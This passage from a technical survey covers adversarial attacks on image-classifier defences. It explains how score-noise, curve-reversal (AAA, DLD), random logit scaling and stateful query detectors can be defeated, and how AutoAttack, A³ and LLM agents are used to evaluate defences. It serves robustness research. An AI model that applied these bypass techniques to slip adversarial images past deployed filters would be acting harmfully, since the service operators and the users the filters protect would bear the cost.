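An attacker can send the same image k times and average the answers, which is the EOT method applied to scores. The difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/k). For this to be as small as the true difference D, the attacker needs

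k = 2σ² / D²

With σ = 0.05, a difference of 0.003 takes about 560 repetitions and a difference of 0.015 takes about 22. Making the probing step five times larger therefore cuts the number of queries by 96%, so an evaluator who varies k but keeps a tiny step has not tested the defence properly.

Khan and colleagues argue that averaging can't remove the error entirely, because the attack takes logarithms and the average of a logarithm differs from the logarithm of an average. But an attacker can average the probabilities before taking the logarithm, and the bias then shrinks as the attacker averages more queries. Khan and colleagues also report that noise still greatly reduced the success of a ZOO attack that averaged its queries and ran for twice as many iterations. A white-box attacker overcame the noise by averaging a small number of samples, so the noise had not removed the adversarial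 examples.

Park, Khan and colleagues (2021) report in *Output Randomization* that adding noise to the scores cut ZOO's success rate to 0%, but they kept ZOO's original probing step of 0.0001. At that step, score noise with σ = 0.01 produces noise in the estimated slope with a standard deviation of about 71, while the slope for one pixel in the cat example is 0.0026. With a step of 0.1, the standard deviation falls to 0.07, which is smaller than the typical slope of 0.15 along a random direction across all the pixels. The 0% is therefore weak evidence that the defence would stop an attacker who changes the probing step.

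A defence published by Qin and colleagues in 2021 instead adds the noise to the image before the model classifies it. According to *Random Logit Scaling*, this lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by 0.78 percentage points with σ = 0.01 and 3.44 with σ = 0.02. The same paper tested averaging against several defences, including the one it proposes, which multiplies all the logits by a random factor. The table shows the success rate of Square Attack on the ResNet-18 at ε = 0.05 when it averages k answers for each image it tries. Without a defence, the attack succeeds every time.

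| Defence | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 25 | k = 50 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the image, σ = 0.01 | 56.8% | 77.4% | 82.7% | 97.0% | 92.8% | 83.7% |
| Noise on the logits, σ = 1 | 56.5% | 66.4% | 69.9% | 87.2% | 88.9% | 84.4% |
| Random factor from 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 50.5% | 55.5% | 62.5% | 72.2% | 74.1% |
| Random factor from 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 41.2% | 42.5% | 75.7% | 70.1% | 73.2% |

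The first three columns come from 2,000 images and up to 1,000 steps per image, and the rest from 1,000 images. If the paper's general cap of 10,000 queries applied, an attacker with k = 100 had only 100 steps, which would explain why the success rate against noise on the image falls again after k = 25. More queries also help the attacker without averaging. With 10,000 queries and k = 1, Square Attack succeeded on 89.8% of images against the same noise.

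### Score curves that point the wrong way

Noise averages out because it is random, so some defenders distort the scores in a fixed way instead. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, proposed a defence, AAA, that makes the margin appear to rise when it is really falling. It divides the possible logit margins into intervals of length τ = 6 and reverses the slope within each. Let l be the true margin and a the midpoint of its interval. The simpler version, AAA-linear, aims to show the margin

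l′ = 2a − l

True margins of 5, 4 and 1 then appear as 1, 2 and 5. An attacker who pushes the true margin from 6.1 to 5.9 sees the reported margin drop from 11.9 to 0.1. The attack keeps that image as its best so far, then rejects almost every real improvement because it looks worse. Positive margins stay positive, so the label does not change.

AAA adjusts the logits to follow this curve and to bring the top probability closer to a calibrated value. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. On CIFAR-10, AAA reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 3.52% to 2.46%, with no loss of accuracy. Under Square Attack with 2,500 queries at ε = 8/255, the defended network kept 80.59% accuracy, compared with 0.09% for the undefended network and 67.44% for an adversarially trained one. AAA was also robust against SignHunter,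 SimBA, NES and the bandit attack. QueryNet, which trains surrogates on the target's answers, reduced accuracy further, to 49.6%.

An attacker who knows about AAA-linear can simply look for higher margins instead of lower ones. Chen and colleagues tried this with 100 queries, and accuracy fell from 81.36% to 57.31%. They therefore offered a second version, AAA-sine, which reverses the slope only in the middle of each interval:

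l′ = l − 0.7τ · sin( 2π(l − a)/τ )

This version kept 76.41% accuracy in the same 100-query test. They also argued that real attackers would not know which defence they faced and would have to spend queries and effort finding out. That may be true of many attackers, but relying on it makes the defence depend on secrecy, which Carlini and colleagues had warned against in 2019.

An attacker can get past the sine curve by temporarily searching for higher displayed margins. As the true margin falls from 6 to 0, the displayed margin falls to 0.19, rises to 5.81 and falls again to 0, so an attacker stuck at 0.19 only has to get past one peak. Two research groups used this in an attack that starts by searching for lower displayed margins and switches direction each time it stops making progress.

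In *Random Logit Scaling*, this attack raised the success rate against AAA-sine on CIFAR-10 from 45.8% to 81.4%. The average number of queries per success rose from 115 to 2,946, which may explain why the 100-query test did not reveal the weakness. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) independently tested much the same attack on ImageNet, with 2,500 queries and ε = 0.05. Their RegNet-Y network's accuracy fell from 61.7% to 41.5% with AAA-sine and from 79.9% to 17.5% with AAA-linear.

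### A broken curve, and how to undo it

Fu and colleagues concluded that a smooth curve will always have stretches that an attacker can follow in one direction or the other. Their own defence, DLD, therefore jumps back and forth between two lines. Let b be the start of the interval that contains the true margin, and r = l − b the distance into it. DLD shows one of

upper line: b + hτ + (1 − h)r

lower line: b + hτ − hr

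with τ = 6 and h = 0.3. It divides each interval into 50 narrow bands and alternates between the lines, so a change of 0.12 in the true margin is enough to switch from one to the other. On the upper line a better adversarial image looks better, and on the lower line it looks worse. An attacker who lands on the lower line while looking for lower margins is likely to get stuck there, and an attacker looking for higher margins gets stuck on the upper line.

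For a version that picks the line at random, the paper proves a limit on attackers who accept only images with a lower displayed margin. If the true margin starts at τ or more, each step changes it by less than s, and DLD picks the upper line with probability p, the attack succeeds with probability at most

p^⌊(τ − s)/s⌋

With τ = 6, s = 1 and p = 0.5, the limit is 1/32, however many queries the attacker makes. It doesn't apply to attackers who use a different rule for accepting images.

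Fu and colleagues ran Square Attack with four such rules. The table shows the accuracy of the RegNet-Y network on 1,000 images that it classifies correctly without an attack.

| Rule for accepting a new image | No defence | AAA-linear | AAA-sine | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only if the margin falls | 3.1% | 79.9% | 61.7% | 76.4% |
| Change direction when stuck | 6.9% | 17.5% | 41.5% | 77.7% |
| Sometimes accept a worse image | 32.4% | 76.7% | 62.1% | 69.4% |
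| Accept worse images less and less often | 61.5% | 68.5% | 62.6% | 66.3% |

The paper treats 66.3% as DLD's worst case and describes it as the outcome when both attacker and defender play optimally. But under the same rule, even the undefended network keeps 61.5% accuracy, although an ordinary attack reduces it to 3.1%. So most of the 66.3% is due to the attack's weakness. The other two networks tested show the same problem. Accuracy is 60.9% with DLD and 58.1% without a defence on one, and 81.4% with DLD and 78.0% without a defence on the other.

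None of the four rules makes use of DLD's formula, which an adaptive attacker would know. Within each interval, the lower line only produces displayed values up to b + 1.8, and the upper line only produces values from b + 1.8 upwards. The displayed value therefore reveals which line it came from. An attacker who knows τ and h can calculate the true margin:

- if l′ − b ≥ 1.8, then l = b + (l′ − b − 1.8)/0.7
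- if l′ − b < 1.8, then l = b + (1.8 − (l′ − b))/0.3

For example, DLD changes a true margin of 4 to either 4.6 or 0.6, and an attacker can recover 4 from either value without knowing which bands belong to which line. If the service returns its scores with enough precision, ordinary Square Attack on the recovered margins should do as well as it does without a defence. Fu and colleagues did not run this attack, so the 3.1% is a prediction, but the algebra makes it very likely. AAA-linear is even easier to invert, apart from the small changes that its calibration step makes. AAA-sine can return the same value for three different true margins, so an attacker can't recover the true margin from one answer.

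Fu and colleagues considered an attack that uses knowledge of the formula, but only against the random version. An attacker can repeat a query until both lines have appeared and then use the higher value. They give the expected number of queries as five when both lines are equally likely. The correct number is three, because the first query shows one line and each later query has an even chance of showing the other.

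DLD keeps the label but can badly distort the confidence. With two classes, a true margin of 5.9 means 99.7% confidence, but if DLD uses the lower line, it shows a margin of 0.03, or 51% confidence. The paper limits the change in the margin to τ but does not measure calibration.

### A random factor

*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) multiplies all the logits by one random factor, which it draws again for each query. The factor is positive, so the order of the classes stays the same. Calibration got worse on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, where factors from 0.5 to 10 raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 2.7% to 4.0%.

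The defence is effective against attacks that keep the best score so far. If an image with a true logit margin of 2.0 is given a random factor of 0.6, the attacker sees 1.2. A better image with a margin of 1.5 will beat this only if its factor is below 0.8, which happens about 3% of the time. With 10,000 queries and no averaging, Square Attack's success fell from 100% to 59.9%, and SignHunter's to 18.8%. NES, which averages over many directions and does not record its best score, still succeeded on 79.4% of images.

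The paper's adaptive test is the averaging experiment in the earlier table, which raised Square Attack's success from 40.5% to 74.1%. There may be a much cheaper attack. The random factor multiplies every gap between logits, so it cancels when the attacker divides one gap by another:

(m·z_cat − m·z_dog) / (m·z_cat − m·z_fox) = (z_cat − z_dog) / (z_cat − z_fox)

The original cat picture has logits of 3, 1 and 0, so this ratio is 0.667 whatever the factor, and it falls to 0.348 after the first change to the picture. It reaches zero exactly when the logits for "dog" and "cat" are equal. An attacker could therefore measure progress with one query per image and no averaging. Croce and Hein's 2020 paper already introduced a loss of this kind, the margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, to stop the scale of the logits from affecting gradient attacks.

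Computing the ratio requires at least three classes and precise scores. With scaling factors of up to 1,000, many probabilities would round to exactly 0 or 1, and the attacker could not compute the ratio from them. But the paper's threat model gives the attacker the scaled logits, which avoids the rounding problem. The paper does not test a ratio, so its results provide little evidence about attackers who use one.

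### A misleading gradient

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) uses the model's own gradients to decide how to distort the scores. Let f be the difference between the two highest probabilities, and f̃ the same difference in the scores that the service returns. For each image, the defence looks for scores that minimise

⟨∇ₓf, ∇ₓf̃⟩

The inner product is lowest when the attacker's apparent gradient points directly away from the true one. The defence keeps the top label and is meant to limit the total change in the probabilities to 0.5. On 1,000 ImageNet images the average change was 0.58, which exceeds the limit, perhaps because the method rescales the scores after the main calculation. The average for AAA was about half as large (0.28). The paper does not report calibration.

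With a cap of 1,000 queries, the defence reduced Square Attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from 99.4% to 30.7%, and SignHunter's from 99.0% to 14.5%. On the ImageNet transformer ViT-B/16, it did worse than AAA against Square Attack, which succeeded on 33.8% of images, compared with 26.7% under AAA.

The paper's two adaptive tests reuse attacks designed for other defences. On ViT-B/16, the attack that averages ten answers succeeded on 24.0% of images, and the attack that had beaten AAA-sine succeeded on 30.1%. The paper gives 30.1% as the worst case, but ordinary Square Attack had already reached 33.8% on the same architecture.

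The paper's measurements also suggest that the apparent gradient is less misleading than the defence's objective is designed to make it. Over 100 steps of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the angle between the true and apparent gradients averaged about 25 to 28 degrees. A small step along a gradient that is 28 degrees off still makes 88% of the best possible progress. For small random steps, an angle of θ degrees leads to a wrong decision with probability θ/180, or about 16% at 28 degrees. This error rate seems too low to explain such a large drop in the attack's success. The defence recalculates its distortion for every image, so the scores may also jump between neighbouring images. If so, wider probing steps might help the attacker, as they did against k-Winners-Take-All.

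This defence is harder to break with algebra than DLD because it has no simple inverse. Its distortion depends on gradients that a black-box attacker cannot see.

### Returning only the label

A service that returns no scores at all gives score-based attacks nothing to work with. But label-only attacks still work, and one of the earliest is the Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published in 2018. It starts with an image that the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original:

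1. Choose a starting image that the model misclassifies, such as random noise or a picture of something else.
2. Take a small random step that keeps the distance to the original about the same.
3. Take a small step towards the original.
4. Query the new image. If the model still gets it wrong, keep it. Otherwise go back to the previous image.
5. Adjust the step sizes. If nearly all the proposals fail, make the steps smaller, and if nearly all succeed, make them larger.
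6. Repeat until the image is close enough to the original or the queries run out.

The Boundary Attack stays close to the boundary between right and wrong answers, where the label often changes and each query can provide up to one bit of information. The attacker can find the boundary by repeatedly halving the line between the original image and the starting image, which takes ten queries to locate it to within a thousandth of the line's length.

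According to Bhagoji and colleagues, the Boundary Attack needs up to 1.2 million queries, which would cost about $2,900 for one image at the Clarifai price mentioned earlier. Later label-only attacks need only thousands of queries, and 5,000 would cost $12.

These attacks also limit what reshaping scores can achieve. DLD, random logit scaling and gradient confusion leave every label unchanged, and AAA changes almost none. A label-only attack therefore runs exactly, or almost exactly, as it would without the defence. The papers on AAA, DLD and random logit scaling acknowledge this, and Fu and colleagues write that in such settings DLD "neither helps nor harms defense". Transferred examples also succeed as often as before. An evaluation with enough queries should therefore give a model with one of these defences about the same robust accuracy as the undefended model, which is often close to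 zero.

### Remembering earlier queries

All query-based attacks send many similar images, whether they use scores or labels. A stateful defence stores queries and looks for this pattern. Steven Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed the idea in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). Their detector uses a neural network E, trained to give similar codes to slightly different versions of the same picture, and computes the average distance from a new query x to its k nearest neighbours among the account's earlier queries:

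d(x) = (1/k) Σⱼ ‖E(x) − E(xⱼ)‖

If d is below a threshold, the service flags the sequence and can close the account. With k = 50, the detector needs 50 earlier queries before it can flag anything. An attack that makes 7,680 queries, like the one that uses random groups of eight pixels, would then need about 154 accounts. But Square Attack needs a median of 67 queries on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, so two accounts would often be enough.

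The threshold also affects ordinary users. Chen, Carlini and Wagner set it to flag about 0.1% of ordinary images. At that rate, a service with a million ordinary queries a day would raise about 1,000 false alarms daily, and more if people upload bursts of photographs or successive video frames.

The detector repeatedly flagged standard attacks, but its designers also proposed an adaptive attack called query blinding. The attacker sends altered copies of an image, such as rotated, shifted or brighter ones, and works out the original's score from the replies without ever sending the original. The copies must be different enough to avoid detection but similar enough for their scores to be useful.

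*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) compares each query with earlier queries from all accounts, so opening new accounts doesn't help an attacker. It rounds the pixel values, computes a hash (a short code) for each of many overlapping segments, and keeps a small selection of these hashes as the image's fingerprint. If a new fingerprint shares enough hashes with an old one, the service rejects the query. Blacklight can in principle detect an attack at its second query. In its designers' tests, it detected all eight attacks, often after a handful of queries, and rejecting the detected queries stopped the attacks.

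An attacker can learn from which queries a service rejects. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023) introduced OARS, a method that uses this information. The attacker first sends pairs of images that differ by varying amounts to find how large a difference avoids rejection. The main attack then uses steps and probes of at least that size, and replaces any query that the service rejects. These changes raised the success rate of standard attacks against Blacklight and similar defences from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets.

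Defenders have since begun to examine how queries relate over time. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps a history of which queries resemble each other, and reports that this reduces the success rate of OARS to about 4%, compared with about 78% against Blacklight. *Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025) compares successive changes to the image instead of the images themselves. Both approaches are promising, but OARS was designed against detectors that compare individual queries. The 4% therefore comes from an attack that was not designed for the new analysis, and an attacker who knew about it might also disguise the order and structure of the queries.

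Stateful detection also changes which attacks are practical against altered scores. Querying one image 25 times and averaging the scores removes much of the noise but is extremely easy to detect. A wider probing step makes the signal larger relative to the noise and makes the queries less alike. An attacker with a good surrogate model may need only one query per image, which leaves no sequence to detect.

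### Is it enough to raise the cost?

Defenders often reply that they don't need to stop every attack. Chen and colleagues aim only to protect against realistic query attacks, which they explicitly distinguish from worst-case robustness. *Random Logit Scaling* concedes that an attacker could cancel out its randomness by repeating queries enough times, but argues that this would take many more queries and be easier to detect. Fu and colleagues add that detection forces attackers to use fewer queries.

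This is a reasonable aim, and the increase in cost can be large. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, a successful attack on AAA-sine took about 26 times as many queries as one on the undefended network. At Clarifai's price, that would raise the cost from about 28 cents to $7. The increase could matter to a spammer who needs a new adversarial image for every message, but hardly to someone who needs to get only one prohibited picture past a filter and can upload the same file repeatedly.

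The increase also has to be measured against the successful attack that needs the fewest queries. *Random Logit Scaling* found that doubling the budget from 5,000 to 10,000 queries raised Square Attack's success rate by only about two percentage points. Without averaging over repeated queries, the attack had stalled, but the paper took the small gain as a sign of genuine robustness. In the paper's test with k = 100, averaging raised the success rate to 74.1%, and an attack that uses a ratio of logit gaps might need no repeated queries. If a defence keeps the label unchanged, a label-only attack sets an upper limit on the number of queries needed, and that limit has fallen from over a million to a few thousand.

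## Designing and automating an evaluation

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues turned the most common mistakes in testing defences into a checklist. They warn against following it blindly, because a useless defence could pass every item, and PGD training, one of the strongest defences known at the time, did not satisfy them all. Each item is there because it would have exposed a flaw in some real evaluation, and an evaluator needs to know that reason to judge whether the check applies.

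### Before the first attack

The evaluator begins with the threat model, because nobody can refute a claim of robustness without knowing which attackers it covers. A spam filter that has to resist outsiders needs a different threat model from a self-driving car's vision system that has to work in the worst case.

The defender may keep a small amount of information secret, as cryptographers do with keys. Carlini and colleagues require that the secret be easy to replace if it leaks, and that an attacker be unable to extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each prediction meet both requirements if the attacker knows their distribution. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because the attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

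Next, the evaluator needs code that runs the whole defence on an image, including any cleaning, voting or rejection. The guided denoiser looked robust because its evaluators tested only part of the defence. Publishing the code and the trained model helps others check the result. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long re-implementing the defences they studied in 2018 as testing their re-implementations.

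The evaluator then measures accuracy without an attack. If the defence can reject inputs, the evaluator varies the rejection threshold and plots the share of attacks caught against the share of ordinary images rejected, because a detector that rejects every image would never give a wrong answer.

### Attacks that check one another

For most defences, the best starting point is a gradient attack on the complete system, with a loss that suits the defence. If this attack fails, other attacks help to show whether the defence stopped it or the attack was poorly suited to the defence.

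| Attack | Reason to run it |
|---|---|
| Gradient attack on the full defence | Usually the strongest, if the gradients are useful |
| Targeted attack on each wrong class | Raising one wrong class can work where lowering the true class gets stuck |
| Transfer attack | Does not need the defence's gradients |
| Score-based attack | Can take steps wide enough to cross small bumps in the loss |
| Label-only attack | Still works if the defence hides or distorts its scores |
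| Random points within the budget | Involves no optimiser that could get stuck |

For the transfer attack, Carlini and colleagues suggest using both the undefended version of the same model and a PGD-trained model as surrogates. For random search, they suggest a few hundred thousand samples for each of about a hundred images. Running many near-identical attacks, such as PGD and BIM, adds little.

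A white-box attacker can do everything other attackers can, so the gradient attack should succeed on almost every image where another attack does. If it doesn't, the evaluator looks at the images where it failed, works out what they have in common, and changes the attack. This step makes the evaluation adaptive, and running a list of attacks can't replace it.

The attacks also need controls. If a defence adds several components to a model, the evaluator can remove those meant to provide security and attack what remains. If the attack still fails, something other than those components is blocking it. An evaluator who invents a new attack should first try it on a model known to be vulnerable, because it is easy to design an attack that never works.

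### The worst attack for each image

If two attacks each fool the model on a different half of the images, accuracy is 50% against either attack alone, but the accuracy to report is 0% because the model classifies no image correctly under both attacks.

Let c(a, x) be 1 if the model still classifies image x correctly under attack a, and 0 if it does not. The evaluator should report

mean over x of [ min over a of c(a, x) ]

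Combined accuracy counts an input as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. It can be lower than the lowest accuracy under any single attack, min over a of [ mean over x of c(a, x) ], but never higher. The difference can't be calculated from the averages alone. If two attacks leave accuracies of p and q, the combined accuracy is at most the smaller of the two and at least p + q − 1 (or zero, if that is negative). With 60% and 70%, it could be anywhere from 30% to 60%.

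In practice, the strongest single attack is often nearly as effective as all the attacks combined. Combining results still matters when comparing defences, because otherwise a paper may report that one defence is better against attack A and another against attack B, which means little if one of the attacks is weak.

### Convergence, curves and settings

The evaluator checks whether an attack has run for long enough by doubling the number of steps. If the success rate rises, the attack had not converged. With ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues expect white-box attacks to converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, though they cite a case that needed a million steps. Black-box attacks often need more than 100,000 queries.

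A plot of success rate against number of queries shows whether the defence or the query limit stopped the attack. If the attack stops at its first success, one run per image is enough to draw the whole curve, because the evaluator can record how many queries each image took. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the final success rate is a poor guide to how an attacker with more queries would do. *AttriGuard* (2026) tests a defence for AI agents against instructions hidden in material they read. It first allows the adaptive attacker 200 queries per case, then extends part of the test to 500 to see whether the limit explains the low success rate. A flat curve is better evidence for the defence than a rising one, but the attack may simply be stuck.

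Plotting accuracy against the perturbation budget ε also tests the attack. Accuracy should keep falling as ε grows and be no better than guessing by ε = 0.5. If the curve levels off well above that, the attack is faulty. An attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation gives the whole curve in one run. PGD needs a fixed budget, so the evaluator can binary search over budgets for each image. If the attack is reliable at each budget, finding the smallest successful one among 32 values takes five runs instead of 32.

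Attacks have other settings, including the step size, the number of random starts and, for score-based attacks, the width of the probing step. Most settings can be adjusted in one direction to make the attack stronger, though this takes more computation. The step size is an exception because it can be too small or too large, so the evaluator has to try several values. Carlini and colleagues recommend at least ten random starts.

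An evaluator can try many attack settings on the test images and keep the best result for each image. Unlike tuning a model on its test images, this does not bias the result for a deterministic model, because each success is a real adversarial example within the perturbation budget. If the threat model limits queries, the queries used in each trial count towards the limit.

### Repeated runs for randomised defences

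A randomised defence may classify the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. If it classifies an attacked image correctly 90% of the time, the chance of at least one error in ten independent runs is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Counting the image as broken after any error is reasonable if the attacker can submit it ten times and needs only one success. If the attacker has a single attempt, the success rate is 10%. The threat model therefore has to include the number of attempts allowed.

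Croce and Hein ran each randomised defence five times and reported the mean and standard deviation. For each image they used the attack that did best on average, so the result did not depend on a single lucky run. At every step, their gradient attacks averaged 20 gradients, and Square Attack accepted a change only if it helped on average over 20 predictions. On one defence they measured 26.3% accuracy, while its designers had reported 52.8%, and the standard deviation of 0.85 points is far too small to explain the gap.

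Carlini and colleagues suggest another test, fixing the defence's random choices at one known value. If the attack still fails, something other than randomness is stopping it, probably a fault in the attack. Once the attack succeeds, the evaluator can gradually restore the randomness and watch the success rate fall.

### Comparing attackers with unequal information

An evaluator also has to decide which published attacks are strongest, but comparisons between them can be unfair. Suya and colleagues sorted the attacks in their survey by whether the attacker can query the target, what the target returns, how much data the attacker has, and how closely that data resembles the training data. They found that papers often compare a new attack with older ones that used less information.

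ODS-RGF uses four surrogate models to choose better directions for its queries. Its designers compared it with Square Attack, which uses no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates in the simplest way they could. They first tried adversarial examples transferred from the surrogates, then ran Square Attack only on the images where these failed.

| Attack | Uses surrogates | Success | Mean queries |
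|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer, then Square Attack | Yes | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF needs more than ten times as many queries as the older attack when both have the same information, so it appears to be an improvement only when the older attack lacks that information. The older attack's low mean of 117 queries in the equal comparison suggests that transfer alone worked on about 95% of the images, since 5% of 2,317 is 116. When the threat model allows surrogates, the simple combination of transfer and the older attack is therefore the better test of a defence.

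Suya and colleagues also object to comparing transfer attacks after a fixed number of steps, because some attacks take much longer per step than others. They ran several targeted attacks for 30 minutes per batch of images. One of them, MIDI-FGSM, succeeded on under 20% of images after the usual 40 steps, but on nearly 80% when given more time. It reached that rate before Admix-FGSM, a more complex attack, could complete 40 steps. It also overtook SMI-FGSM, which performs slightly better over the same number of steps but takes about twice as long per step.

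Knowing when to stop a transfer attack is harder. The attacks fooled the surrogates almost immediately, but their success on the target kept rising long afterwards, so stopping at the first success on the surrogate would have understated the attacks' strength. The surrogate's loss was also an unreliable guide, since against one adversarially trained target, success peaked after about ten steps while the surrogate's loss continued to rise. Suya and colleagues recommend running attacks until success on the target levels off, which an evaluator can measure, though a real attacker without query access cannot.

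They also recommend difficult tests, such as targeted attacks, small budgets and robust targets. On undefended models with a large budget, almost every attack succeeds nearly 100% of the time. Against an adversarially trained model, the success rates of the best and worst attacks differed by about 30 percentage points.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein thought that evaluators who tried to follow the 2019 checklist still failed because they had to tune attacks by hand. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail:

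1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
2. APGD with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
3. FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, aimed at the same nine classes.
4. Square Attack, with up to 5,000 queries.

APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, so that it searches broadly at first and more finely later. It starts with steps of 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole permitted range. In a 100-step run, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far.

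AutoAttack includes Square Attack mainly for models whose misleading gradients weaken the other three attacks. The table shows why AutoAttack needs all four, listing the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031.

| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, scale-free loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with extra data | 61.7% | 59.5% | 60.1% | 66.6% | 59.5% |
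| Feature Scatter | 64.4% | 37.3% | 38.5% | 59.1% | 36.6% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Network trained with an alternative to cross-entropy | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |

The attacks largely agree on the first network, where Square Attack is the weakest. Square Attack is by far the strongest on k-Winners-Take-All, where FAB finds no adversarial examples. A score-based attack that beats three gradient attacks by this much is a clear sign of masked gradients. Square Attack was also the strongest component on most of the MNIST models.

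AutoAttack is much more reliable than the tests in many defence papers, but its attacks don't change to suit the defence. It left the k-Winners-Take-All network with 18.5% accuracy, whereas the attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed by hand left a similar network with 0.16%. Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test for new defences.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it then listed over 120 models, each with its accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known accuracy. The AutoAttack figure allows like-for-like comparisons between models, while the best known figure can reflect stronger attacks, including adaptive ones, that AutoAttack does not contain. The best known figure is therefore the better guide to a model's robustness, although the two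 will be equal if nobody has tried a stronger attack.

### Searching for an adaptive attack

Tramèr and colleagues (2020) argued that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own analysis and tuning. Yao, Bielik and colleagues tried to automate part of this work in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021). They observed that experts mostly build adaptive attacks from the same parts, so they collected these parts and wrote a program, A³, that searches combinations of them.

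1. A³ first looks for a version of the network that is easier to attack. It tries removing layers or replacing their gradients with a BPDA stand-in, and tests each change with one standard attack. The resulting images must still fool the real defence.
2. It tries 64 combinations of attack, loss and settings on 100 images, using the results so far to choose the next combination.
3. It keeps the best quarter of them, tests these on twice as many images, and repeats this until one is left.
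4. It sets aside the images that the winning attack fools and searches for another attack on the rest. By default it builds a sequence of three attacks.

Yao and colleagues tested A³ on 24 defences and report that it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on ten of them, measured in percentage points of accuracy. Two of the ten results needed extra resources, including the 50.8-point gain, which used a sequence of eight attacks instead of three. With the default settings, the gain was at least three points on nine defences, and the largest was 38.1 points.

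The tenth defence, an adversarially trained k-Winners-Take-All network, shows how much a time limit can affect the measured accuracy. The network's accuracy was 64.9% under AutoAttack and 63.6% under A³. When Yao and colleagues raised A³'s limit to 30 seconds per image for each attack, accuracy fell to 17.7%, but the final attack took 38 hours to run instead of under two.

For three defences, they compared A³ with attacks that humans had designed and that its library did not contain:

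| Defence | AutoAttack | A³ | Attack designed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector by Stutz and colleagues | 77.6% | 39.5%, or 26.9% with eight attacks | 31.6% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 5.4% | 2.3% | 0.16% |
| Detector by Hu and colleagues | 6.3% | 3.1% | 0% |

For the second comparison, Yao and colleagues removed NES from A³'s library because it was already known to break that defence. A³ found a different attack that worked almost as well. On the third defence, it chose a rather weak form of PGD, which evaded the detector because it did not make the classifier overconfident.

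On five leading models from RobustBench, all adversarially trained, A³ and AutoAttack differed by less than 0.1 points. Either AutoAttack was already close to the true accuracy, or both programs lacked the same effective attack method. The attack sequences A³ found for these models were all variations of APGD, so their agreement with AutoAttack is not independent evidence that AutoAttack was close.

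A³ weakens the claim of Tramèr and colleagues but does not refute it. A program can do much of the trial and error in an adaptive attack. But the parts that A³ combined came from attacks that people had already designed, some of them against the same defences that A³ attacked, such as thermometer encoding. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that automated methods could not then invent a truly new attack.

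Image defences suit automated evaluation unusually well. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper on language-model defences, points out that simple algorithms such as PGD find adversarial examples against image defences far more effectively than any human could, whereas in most of computer security people find the best attacks, with software as an aid. Humans still had to choose the loss and repair the gradients.

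### AI agents as evaluators

Language models can read a defence's code and write new code, so they are not limited to a fixed library of parts. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *AutoAdvExBench* to test whether the models can break published defences without help. They narrowed over 600,000 papers down to 211 suitable defence papers with public code, and got the code running for 46. Some papers had several defences or implementations, which gave 51 in total. They added 24 defences with short, clear code from a self-study course.

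The agent receives the defence's code, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, and has to return 1,000 altered images. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half of its accuracy without an attack. Simply asking a model to write an attack never worked, even with eight attempts, so the researchers gave the agent tools for running code and split the task into four steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best model in this first test, and the table shows for how many of the 51 real defences it completed each step.

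| Step | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence in a standard form | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Get a single FGSM step to work | 13 |
| Break the defence with an iterative attack | 11 |

Of the 40 failures, 29 came before the agent had attacked anything, and in 20 of those it could not run the defence in a standard form. Old software was a major obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of the TensorFlow library. Failures to run the code are weak evidence of whether an agent can devise an adaptive attack.

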